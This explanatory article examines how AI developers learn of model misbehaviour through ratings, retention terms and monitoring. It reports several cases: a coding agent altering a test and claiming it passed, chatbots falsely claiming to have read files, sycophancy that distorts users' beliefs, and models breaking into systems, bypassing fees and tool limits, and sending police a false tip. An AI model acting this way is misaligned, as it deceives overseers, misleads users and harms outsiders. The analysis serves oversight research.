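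Automated systems can flag content without a complaint. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated on May 4, lists the tools the company uses to find content that may break its rules. They include reasoning models, blocklists, classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories) and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files).

These systems mostly look for misuse by people. Suppose the woman, furious at her former manager, had typed that she wanted to burn down his house. A classifier might flag the conversation for that sentence but miss the chatbot's false claim about the doctor's letter, which contains no threats, sexual material or dangerous instructions. The conversation would then be in one system because she used the rating to report the chatbot, and in another because the classifier flagged her for possible misuse.

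OpenAI typically responds to a flag by warning the user or blocking the model from answering. It may also prevent the user from sharing the chat and, in rare cases, ban the account. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies and train models for its Safeguards team, which works on preventing misuse.

Still, the separation isn't complete. OpenAI's tools check the model's responses as well as the user's prompts, so they could catch a chatbot that produces unrequested violent or sexual text. Anthropic's terms also allow it to use flagged conversations to "advance our safety research", which could include research on misbehavior. But a system designed to recognize forbidden content will have difficulty detecting a politely worded lie, and it is unlikely to flag a coding agent that deletes a folder without permission.

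A company's count of flagged conversations is a poor measure of how its models behave. If the count doubled, the most likely explanations would be more misuse or a more sensitive classifier.

### Which reports reach a safety team

The woman would probably like to know whether anyone who works on deception will see her complaint. The companies publish fragments of an answer.

Besides the "trained team of experts", OpenAI refers to "integrity and safety teams" that refine its policies, processes and tools. People can appeal against enforcement by writing to trustandsafety@openai.com. OpenAI mentions its Model Quality team only in connection with unreliable sources, though the name suggests that the team might also handle reports about the model's behavior. The team may review "other content", which could equally mean a report of deception or other web pages.

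OpenAI doesn't describe any route in its public reporting instructions from a user's report to the researchers who study deception or other misbehavior. Such a route may exist inside the company.

Anthropic gives somewhat better evidence that reports are checked. In September 2025, it said it monitored the address usersafety@anthropic.com for "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses from Claude" to improve the model. Its Usage Policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, offers the thumbs-down button as an alternative to that address. Anthropic does not specify who or what reads the messages, or how they are passed on.

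The June 2025 version of Anthropic's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content* told users they could report such content "to our Trust and Safety team" by selecting thumbs-down. The 2026 instructions no longer say this and instead direct complaints about rule-breaking content to a form. Anthropic may have changed its process or only reworded a help article, and the public record doesn't show which.

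If a report reaches Anthropic's Safeguards team, the people who read it may work on at least one kind of misbehavior, sycophancy. *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025) describes the team's efforts to reduce sycophancy, along with its work on conversations about suicide and self-harm. This makes it more plausible that someone would recognize a flattering answer as a fault in the model, but it isn't evidence that ordinary thumbs-downs go to that team.

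Google refers only to "specially trained teams", without naming them or describing their training. It says one purpose of feedback is safety, because feedback helps the company "detect and avoid unsafe requests or responses in the future". Since the model generates the responses, this purpose could cover misbehavior, depending on what Google counts as unsafe.

A user reporting a serious case of deception to Anthropic should probably write to its safety address. At OpenAI, the "Safety or Legal concern" option at least comes with a published promise of expert review. At Google, feedback with a written explanation is the best of the documented options. In each case, the user relies on a reader to notice that the complaint is about the model's conduct and to know which colleague to send it to.

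### Privacy and useful evidence

A developer can do much more with a complaint when it includes the surrounding conversation. In the woman's case, the thumbs-down alone would show that she disliked a message. The reply she rated would also show that the chatbot claimed to have read six documents, but the developer would need the earlier messages and the files to see that the claim was false.

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its responses worse. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed "to identify or reproduce bugs". Anthropic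 ended by asking users to keep pressing thumbs-down and using the /bug command.

These were technical faults rather than deception, and privacy was only one of several reasons Anthropic took weeks to find them. Its tests had also missed them. But misbehavior would be at least as hard to find, because a false claim about a document usually can't be spotted from a single line, as a stray Thai character can.

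Storing flagged conversations helps the engineer, but it also gives careful users a reason not to flag them. In *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, a ChatGPT user, o.auth, had moved from a team account to a personal one and turned off training. The user then noticed thumbs buttons that the team account had not shown, and worried that they meant OpenAI was using the conversations for training. Another user replied that the buttons appear whatever the setting, and that nothing goes into training unless the user sends feedback. To explain what feedback involves, this user had to quote OpenAI's instructions for a different product and guess that ChatGPT worked the same way.

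That is one person's worry, posted on a forum, and the companies don't publish how many people decide against rating a response for this reason. But the concern is reasonable, and it will matter most to people whose conversations contain something private. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 deceptive answers in conversations about recipes and 1,000 in conversations about illness. If users rate 2 percent of the first group and 0.5 percent of the second, the developer receives 20 complaints about recipes and 5 about illness. It might conclude that its model deceives users four times as often about cooking as about medicine, when it does so equally often.

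OpenAI and Google both advise users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want a reviewer to see. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help someone who has already shared such information by the time they have a complaint. The woman uploaded the doctor's letter because her case depended on it. She had training turned off and no plan to report anything, and the letter was already in the conversation when the chatbot misled her.

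She has two ways around the problem, neither very good. She could open a new chat, upload six harmless documents, and see whether the chatbot makes the same false claim. If it does, she can rate that conversation without sharing anything private. If it doesn't, she has spent twenty minutes and has nothing to report, even though the original fault was real. She could also send only the relevant lines to Anthropic's safety address or OpenAI's customer support, but then the developer would have to rely on her account of the rest of the conversation.

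The companies could make this easier by separating two permissions they now combine, one for staff to read the conversation to investigate the complaint and one for the company to train on it. Users could then grant the first and refuse the second. Microsoft already does something similar in its office programs, where it asks separately for the chat history and logs.

Another question means more work for the user, and some people will give up when they see it. These problems seem small if the software saves the thumbs-down before asking, and only asks people who have opted out of training. The company might also lose training data from users who would have agreed without thinking about it. That is a real loss to the company, but all of that data would come from conversations that users had asked it not to use.

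A company could also let the user choose how much to send: the single response, the messages around it, or the whole conversation. This would work well for reporting a wrong date or an insulting remark, but less well for the false claim about the documents, because a user who removes the private files also removes the evidence. There, a short retention period would probably protect privacy better than a smaller report. An engineer needs the doctor's letter for a few weeks to reproduce a fault, but Anthropic's policy allows the company to keep it for five years.

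## Business accounts, APIs and zero data retention

Many people use a chatbot through their employer or inside another company's product. The developer's customer is then the business that signed the contract, and the terms differ from those for personal accounts. The business may give its staff accounts on a chat product such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise. It may also use the API (application programming interface), which lets its own software send prompts to the model and receive responses. A business that builds the model into a product for others to use is called a deployer.

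Business and API terms protect conversations better than consumer terms do, so they often leave the developer with little to investigate when its model misbehaves.

### The default terms

Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. It still keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which can include prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, normally for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm.

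Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar 30-day limit for the company's API. Conversations in its business chat products remain until someone deletes them. The longer limits for flagged conversations and feedback are the same as on personal accounts.

Thirty days is enough time to notice an insulting reply, but it may not be enough to discover an agent's mistakes. If an accountant finds in March that an agent altered a spreadsheet through the API in January, the developer will probably have deleted the session.

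Feedback is an exception to the no-training rule for business accounts and APIs too. Anthropic may train on business chats and coding sessions that someone explicitly reports with the thumbs buttons or in a bug report. As with personal accounts, it stores the whole conversation. OpenAI treats feedback in its Playground, a web page for trying out models, as one way for an API customer to opt in to sharing data.

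An employee can share a conversation with the developer in one tap, though the material in it may belong to the employer or a client. For example, a junior lawyer who gives a bad summary a thumbs-down could be disclosing a confidential settlement.

### Who can switch feedback off

Anthropic lets the employer prevent this. According to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*, an owner can change the "Rate chats" setting for the whole organization. *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console* describes a similar switch for administrators of the Console, the website where businesses manage their use of the API.

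Anthropic's *Data usage* explains how to disable Claude Code's /feedback command, which sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code. Another setting turns off the satisfaction survey. A company can also send the survey ratings to its own monitoring system instead of to Anthropic.

These are sensible controls for a law firm or a hospital. But an employer that turns off ratings also removes the easiest way for its staff to report a deceptive answer. It could give staff an internal address for reports instead and pass on whatever is safe to share, but someone would have to set that up and read the messages.

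Anthropic's terms have given employers more reason for caution. In an earlier, undated version of *Data usage*, Anthropic promised to keep Claude Code feedback transcripts for only 30 days, because they might be sensitive, and not to train generative models on them. It now keeps transcripts sent through /feedback for five years.

Claude Code also has a more limited way to share a session, but users cannot choose when to use it. After the survey question, it sometimes asks whether Anthropic may look at the session transcript. If the programmer agrees, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and cannot train on it. A careful user would want a separate permission for investigation much like this one, but available whenever the agent has done something wrong.

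### Zero data retention

Some customers don't want the developer to keep their conversations for even 30 days. Under zero data retention, the developer does not store a business customer's prompts and responses after processing them, subject to stated exceptions. Both companies require customers to get approval first.

OpenAI's API terms and Anthropic's *API and data retention* are undated, but the OpenAI terms refer to a shutdown on September 24, 2026, and the Anthropic document lists models released in November 2026.

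| | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 or later |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Eligible parts of the API | Eligible parts of the API; Claude Code used with a business API key; Claude Code on some Enterprise plans, under a separate offering |
| Main exclusions | Saved conversations, uploaded files, batches of requests, fine-tuning jobs | Team and Enterprise chat apps, the Console, uploaded files, batches of requests, code run on Anthropic's servers |
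| What the developer may still keep | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Flagged prompts and responses, for up to 2 years; safety classifier results; anything the law requires |

Customers can easily overlook the exclusions, and Anthropic warns them not to rely on the API to block an excluded feature. If a company with zero data retention uploads a file through one of these features, Anthropic stores it under that feature's ordinary rules. The file might later help an investigator, but the company could be surprised that Anthropic has it.

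The other exceptions mostly concern misuse. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its Usage Policy. OpenAI can give written notice and withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Neither exception is likely to apply when an agent politely lies about its work.

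### Why businesses want it

Customers have good reasons for wanting these terms. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions financial records, health data, confidential plans and unpublished research. Some OpenAI customers have promised the people they serve that no outside company will keep such material. Not keeping logs also removes the risk that someone will steal them.

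Anthropic heard further objections when it consulted more than 100 business customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many of these customers follow strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A company that adds another outside firm to store its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend its contracts with them.

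But the legal reasons don't always require immediate deletion. Anthropic offers customers covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, an arrangement that allows storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs. It recommends this instead of zero data retention for organizations that handle protected health information. A hospital could therefore comply with the law and still leave evidence for an investigation. A bank may not have that option if it has promised its clients that nobody else will store their records.

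### Changes for the strongest models in 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers that had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and a system that examines each request separately and then discards it could miss the pattern.

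OpenAI, by contrast, promised on August 19 to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert without the conversation. The customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share more.

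In September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models designated on November 9, still requires at least 30 days of data retention by default. Eligible customers can use zero data retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications until they move to the new system.

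Anthropic's system sends alerts directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The customer's security team must now deal with them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This helps a bank detect a stolen password, but Anthropic could end up knowing less about its own model than the bank does.

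Both companies were concerned with more than misuse. Anthropic lists "autonomous misbehavior" among the dangers of its strongest models, but the signals it describes are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. If OpenAI's system detected such a case, the company would learn that something of that type had happened, but would need the customer's help to find out why.

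### Does a thumbs-down work?

In most API use under zero data retention, the user has no thumbs-down button from the AI developer. The API returns a response to the customer's software, and any button beside that response belongs to whoever built the software.

Zero data retention doesn't cover Claude's business chat apps, so the feedback buttons there work unless the employer has disabled them. If an engineer rates a response in the chat app, Anthropic can keep the conversation, even if the company has zero data retention for its API and the engineer assumes that it covers the app too.

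Claude Code is a special case because zero data retention can cover it. Anthropic's instructions imply that a programmer at a company with zero data retention can still answer the satisfaction survey, but Anthropic never asks for the transcript afterward. For Claude Code on Enterprise plans with zero data retention, Anthropic also blocks features that require it to store prompts or responses. The /feedback command is almost certainly one of them, since its purpose is to send Anthropic a conversation.

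OpenAI's position is less clear. Its list of API endpoints, the addresses to which software sends each kind of request, includes none for rating a response. Submitting feedback in the Playground shares data with OpenAI, so a customer with zero data retention should ask what happens to that data before submitting any.

### Models bought through a cloud company

Many businesses buy a model through a cloud company they already use, which can put another organization between the user and the developer. These arrangements vary even for the same Anthropic model. The table combines Anthropic's API terms with its undated Claude Code instructions. The data processor is the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf.

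| Where the customer gets Claude | Data processor | Claude Code's /feedback command |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | On by default |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Off by default |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Off by default |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Off by default |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Off by default |

(Google Cloud also sells a version that Anthropic manages, for which Anthropic is the data processor.)

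The last column matters because two programmers could use the same agent and see the same misbehavior, but only the one whose company buys directly from Anthropic would have a working report command by default. The satisfaction survey stays on in every case, so Anthropic may get a low score from the other programmer without an explanation.

Amazon's rules are the most detailed. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as of June 2026, customers of Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, can choose to have no prompts or responses stored, to follow each model's default, or to let Amazon share data with the model's developer. Under the default, Amazon may keep data to prevent abuse but does not share it with the developer.

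At that time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were exceptions. A customer had to allow sharing before using them, and Anthropic could then keep the prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Claude Opus 4.8 did not require sharing. If a safety classifier declined a Fable 5 request and the customer used the resulting credit to send it to Opus 4.8, Anthropic did not receive the Opus response, so it might have seen the question but not a misleading answer to it.

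Unlike Amazon's instructions, Anthropic's later ones say that the data retained for Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform stays in the cloud company's environment. Amazon may have changed its arrangement after June, or one of the two accounts may be wrong. If the later instructions are correct, a developer whose model misleads someone on Bedrock would have to ask the customer for the conversation, even when Amazon has a copy.

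With Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic handles the data itself, and the customer sets retention separately for each Azure subscription. A company with zero data retention on one subscription must create another to use the strongest models under the standard rules.

### When the rating goes to a deployer

The reporting chain is longer when the report comes from a deployer's customer. Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on Claude and runs it through Bedrock. A man asks whether his policy covers a burst pipe. The assistant replies that it has checked his policy and he is covered, but it never opened the policy. When the insurer rejects his claim, he goes back to the chat and taps thumbs-down.

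His rating goes to the insurer. If somebody there reads it, the obvious response is to pay the claim or apologize, and perhaps to add an instruction for the assistant to open the policy first. These steps help the man, but Anthropic doesn't learn from them that its model claimed to have made a check it hadn't made.

Anthropic would find out only if an employee of the insurer recognized that the model was at fault, got permission to share a customer's conversation, and knew where to send it. The insurer may also prefer not to describe its assistant's false promises in writing while customers are disputing their claims.

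The deployer may have no duty to report the misbehavior either. OpenAI, for example, makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. These duties cover a user who asks for help with fraud, but they don't require the deployer to tell OpenAI about a model that misleads an honest user.

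A deployer that does want to report misbehavior can often file a better report than the man could. The insurer has his policy, the assistant's log and the hidden instructions that the insurer gave the model. Those instructions might explain the whole problem. If the insurer instructed the assistant to reassure every customer that it had checked their policy, the first thing to correct would be the insurer's prompt.

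The developer of a downloadable model may receive nothing. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can run them on their own computers. If the insurer had used such a model, the developer would have no log or automated flag, and perhaps no contract through which to ask questions. The insurer might also have trained the model further, so the developer could not be sure that the fault was in its original version.

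One advantage of downloadable models is that an outside researcher who hears about the false claim can run exactly the same version and try to reproduce it, as long as the deployer says which version it used and shares enough of the prompt.

### A falsified test inside a bank

A programmer at a bank with zero data retention asks Claude Code to repair the software that calculates interest on late payments. One test checks for a charge of $14.20, but the repaired software produces $12.40. Claude Code changes the test to check for $12.40, runs it again and reports that everything passes. A colleague notices the changed number two weeks later.

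Anthropic probably kept neither the prompt nor the response. Its safety classifiers examined the session as it happened, but a request to repair banking software and an edit to one number both look harmless. If the programmer answered the satisfaction survey that afternoon, they probably gave a good rating, because the agent seemed to have finished the job.

The bank still has the evidence, because Claude Code stores a transcript on the programmer's computer for 30 days by default, and the bank's record of code changes should show the old and new versions of the test. If the colleague had noticed after six weeks, the record of changes would probably remain, but the transcript would be gone. Investigators could then see what changed, but not what the agent had claimed about it or whether the programmer had told it to update the test.

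The /feedback command is probably blocked, so if the programmer wants to tell Anthropic, the practical choices are a support ticket, Anthropic's email address for safety issues, or the bank's contact on Anthropic's sales team. The bank's lawyers may remove the source code before they approve the message. Anthropic would then receive something like "the agent changed a failing test and told us it had passed", which clearly describes serious misbehavior but leaves out most of what an engineer needs.

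Anthropic could not reconstruct the missing parts, so it would not know whether the agent had recognized that the original figure was correct, or whether the bank had pressed it in its instructions to finish without failures. It also could not search the sessions of other customers with zero data retention for the same trick. It could search the business conversations it does keep, as far as those customers' contracts allow, but banks and hospitals might be underrepresented among them.

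With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank could keep recent sessions in its own cloud storage, where its security team might find the altered test even if the programmer had deleted the local transcript. The automated monitoring would probably not flag the altered test, since the edit involves no cyberattack, biological weapon or stolen password. Anthropic would still depend on the bank to notice the problem and decide to share it.

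The bank should probably recreate the problem without using its own code. The programmer could write a small, invented billing program with a similar fault, give the agent the same instructions, and run the task 50 times in a workspace without zero data retention. If the agent falsified the test in three runs, the bank could send Anthropic all 50 transcripts. They would contain no client data, and they would show roughly how often the agent cheats on that task, which a single session can't. However, the work might take a day, and the bank has already repaired its own test.

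## Misbehavior that users do not flag

The programmer at the bank did not complain at first because the agent had hidden the falsified test. Misbehavior can also go unreported because the user enjoys it, as people often enjoy flattery. Other users notice the damage but blame themselves or mistake the damage for an ordinary error. Sometimes the model harms a person who isn't using it and has no feedback button.

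A developer that waits for complaints will tend to miss all of these cases, and might take the silence as a sign that its model is behaving well.

### When the user likes the answer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 AI models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models disagreed with that judgment in 51 percent of cases.

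The researchers then ran two experiments to find out how people react to such answers. In the first, 804 people each read about a quarrel, imagined that they were the person at fault, and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o, assigned at random.

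| Participants' answers, sycophantic version compared with critical | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
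| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

These figures may exaggerate how much people prefer flattery. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most people would want. A reply that sympathized with the user and then raised the other person's point of view might have scored as well as the flattering one. The participants also answered a survey on a seven-point scale, so a 9 percent difference in scores can't be converted into a number of thumbs-ups.

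The participants' descriptions of the chatbot reveal more about why users stay silent. People who had talked to the sycophantic version called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as people who had talked to the critical version did. They apparently liked the flattery without recognizing it, and users who think an assessment is honest have no reason to report it.

### Half a million rated conversations

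In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how users rate such answers in real life. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They analyzed 563,612 interactions that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones.

They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion of a government plot, tell them whether they are a good person, or write every message they send to a romantic partner. The category is broader than sycophancy, but flattering agreement was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs.

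Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests to debug code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. When it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written.

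The researchers then calculated each group's positivity rate, the share of rated conversations that received a thumbs-up. The baseline for all rated conversations was 79.8 percent.

Positivity rates were above this baseline for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The rates were substantially below it when there were signs that the user's value judgments or actions had become distorted.

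Thumbs-downs therefore seem better at identifying conversations that users regret than conversations that leave users with false beliefs. The researchers also examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not users had rated them. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users thought that intelligence agencies were watching them, and thanked Claude with remarks like "you've opened my eyes". Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still expressed their false belief, and a person who holds such a belief is more likely to thank the chatbot than to report it.

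One limitation of the ratings as evidence is that Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the whole conversation up to the rated message, so it's unclear which part the user was rating. For example, a man might spend an hour hearing from Claude that his neighbors are spying on him, then ask it to shorten a letter to his landlord and give a thumbs-up because the letter is good.

The researchers also don't know how the same man would have rated an answer that questioned his suspicions. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly fill this gap because they randomly assigned people to the two kinds of answer, but the experiments involved quarrels rather than delusions.

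Feedback also comes only from users who choose to give it. People may be more likely to press a button when an answer is especially good or bad, and someone who is uneasy about a conversation may close it without giving feedback.

Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subjects, which suggests that emotional conversations don't look popular merely because programmers give low ratings when code fails. Timing could still account for some of the difference. Positivity rates and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential both rose over the period, so the conversations the researchers flagged came disproportionately from months when users rated everything more highly. The average positivity rate from June to October 2025 was about 83 percent. If every flagged conversation had come from those months, timing alone would have put the group about three points above the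 baseline.

The low ratings for distorted actions result partly from the definition. Claude Opus 4.5 had instructions to count an action as distorted only if the user regretted it and connected the regret to the AI's influence. Unsurprisingly, people who have just blamed Claude for something also give it a thumbs-down. Users who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation aren't in this group.

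The classifier was also imperfect. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level severity scale, but it could still rate a conversation moderate when a person would rate it mild. This matters because the comparison counted only moderate and severe conversations.

Even with these problems, the study gives good reason not to use the positivity rate as a measure of good behavior. It rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, while conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the same data. A product team that watched only the thumbs would have seen a steady improvement. (If the developer also trained on those ratings, it could make the problem worse.)

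Claude may well have improved for most users over that year, and it probably became better at coding. The researchers cannot tell whether the increase in disempowerment potential came from the models, from changes in who was rating them, or from users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. But both trends could have occurred together, and the ratings do not distinguish users whose code Claude fixed from users whose conspiracy theories it supported.

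Another result in the paper is weaker than it looks. In months when a larger share of rated conversations was about mental health, a larger share also had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. This could mean that users are drawn to such conversations. But the correlation is based on only about 14 monthly figures, and any two quantities that both rise over a year will be correlated, whatever the cause. The authors rightly draw few conclusions from it.

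### A high average can hide threats

Mostly positive ratings can also hide misbehavior, even when the affected users hate it. In February 2023, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of ratings for its new AI-powered Bing in the first week were thumbs-ups, but Bing's chatbot was threatening some users during the same period.

These facts are compatible because a few threats barely change the positivity rate. Suppose, using invented counts, that users had rated 100,000 answers, including 50 threats, and had given every threat a thumbs-down. If Microsoft had prevented all 50, the positivity rate would have risen from 71 percent to 71.04 percent. Nobody would notice that change on a chart, although most people would consider a chatbot that threatens its users a serious problem.

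Averages are still useful for finding common faults, such as slow answers or a broken feature. To find rare and serious ones, the developer needs to read individual complaints. The same applies to comparisons between two versions of a product, such as the A/B test in which users seemed to like OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### When the user cannot see it

Like the programmer at the bank, a user may in good faith give a good rating to an agent whose work only looks right. The user would have to inspect the log to find out what the agent did, and one of the main reasons people use agents is to avoid that sort of work.

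Even specialists with access to the logs can miss serious misbehavior. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed transcripts from other tests that had also been online. Staff noticed this only in August 2026, while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which had been recorded in the company's files for about seven months.

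The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This kind of search is probably the best way to find hidden misbehavior, because it doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious. But it has to cover the right transcripts. The first search failed because Anthropic was wrong about which tests had internet access, and better software for reading the transcripts would not have corrected that. Searching customers' conversations on the same scale would also raise the same privacy problems as keeping them.

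Ordinary users are in a much worse position than these testers to notice misbehavior, because they usually see one conversation at a time and have no other runs to compare it with. The woman who uploaded six documents discovered that the chatbot had not read her doctor's letter only because she knew what the letter said. If the document had been a long contract she had never read, she might have given the answer a thumbs-up.

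### When the user blames themselves

Some people see the damage but do not think of it as the chatbot's misbehavior. Among the 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a group of about 50 in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately. Some blamed Claude, writing things like "you made me do stupid things", but others wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. The researchers' summary mentions crying and self-blame.

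The self-blame is understandable. According to Anthropic, users in potentially disempowering conversations generally ask for this kind of help and accept it with little resistance. A man who asks a chatbot for an angry message to his sister and sends it unchanged is at least partly responsible if she stops speaking to him. But the developer would still want to know that its model had escalated a family quarrel without asking what he hoped to achieve. He is unlikely to report this if he thinks the only mistake was his own.

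The study probably undercounts people like him. Its classifier was instructed to look for an explicit connection between the AI and the user's action, and not to treat remarks such as "I'm so stupid" as evidence of one. This was sensible, because people also tell chatbots about mistakes they made without any help, but it means that users who blame themselves completely are the least likely to be counted.

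The rating buttons also appear too early. The man sees them with the draft, which he likes. The quarrel follows that evening or the next week, and to report the draft he would then have to find the old conversation and change his rating. Few people will think of doing that during a family quarrel.

A developer could address the timing by asking a small random sample of users, several days later, whether they acted on an answer and whether they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that AI assistants periodically check in with users. Delayed questions would probably find more cases like the angry message. They would be less useful for the man who thinks his neighbors are spying on him, since he might be even more certain a week later. Someone who has just gone through a breakup might not welcome the questions, so users should be able to turn them off.

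Users also fail to report misbehavior when they mistake it for ordinary error. Regular users learn that chatbots get facts wrong, and many products display a warning about it. The warning is useful, but it may teach users to treat a false claim of having run a test or read a file as just another factual mistake.

### When the harm falls on somebody else

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state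 or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and on July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model filled in the tip form and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

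The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

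Fortune does not explain how Anthropic found the tip, or why it took so long. Anthropic most likely found it by searching stored transcripts, since it had found the break-ins that way and its larger search had included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It probably took so long because nobody was watching for this behavior when it happened. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", which suggests that the monitoring did not work in July.

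No complaint was likely to arrive in the meantime, because this was an automated test with no ordinary user to read the tip and object. The spam filter protected the investigators from a false lead, but it also kept the tip from the people most likely to notice that it made no sense. A detective who read it would naturally have suspected a prank by a person. The police could not have learned from the wording Anthropic published that an AI model had written the tip, let alone which company to contact.

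Outside a test there would usually be a user, but the user might not report the misbehavior. Suppose someone asks an agent for a set of property records, and the agent finds a way around the website's fee. The user gets the records quickly and for free, and gives a thumbs-up. The county that runs the website loses the fee and has, at most, a strange entry in its server log. According to Fortune, Anthropic calls most of the behavior it disclosed "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Users are likely to give persistence positive feedback as long as any harm falls on someone else.

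The outsider can also be someone the user knows. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude confidently labeled users' partners "manipulative", "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and users decided to end relationships on that basis. The labels may sometimes have been accurate, and a person in an abusive relationship may badly need to hear one. When a label was wrong, it harmed the partner, but the user felt supported and had no reason to complain, and the partner probably never learned that a chatbot had been involved.

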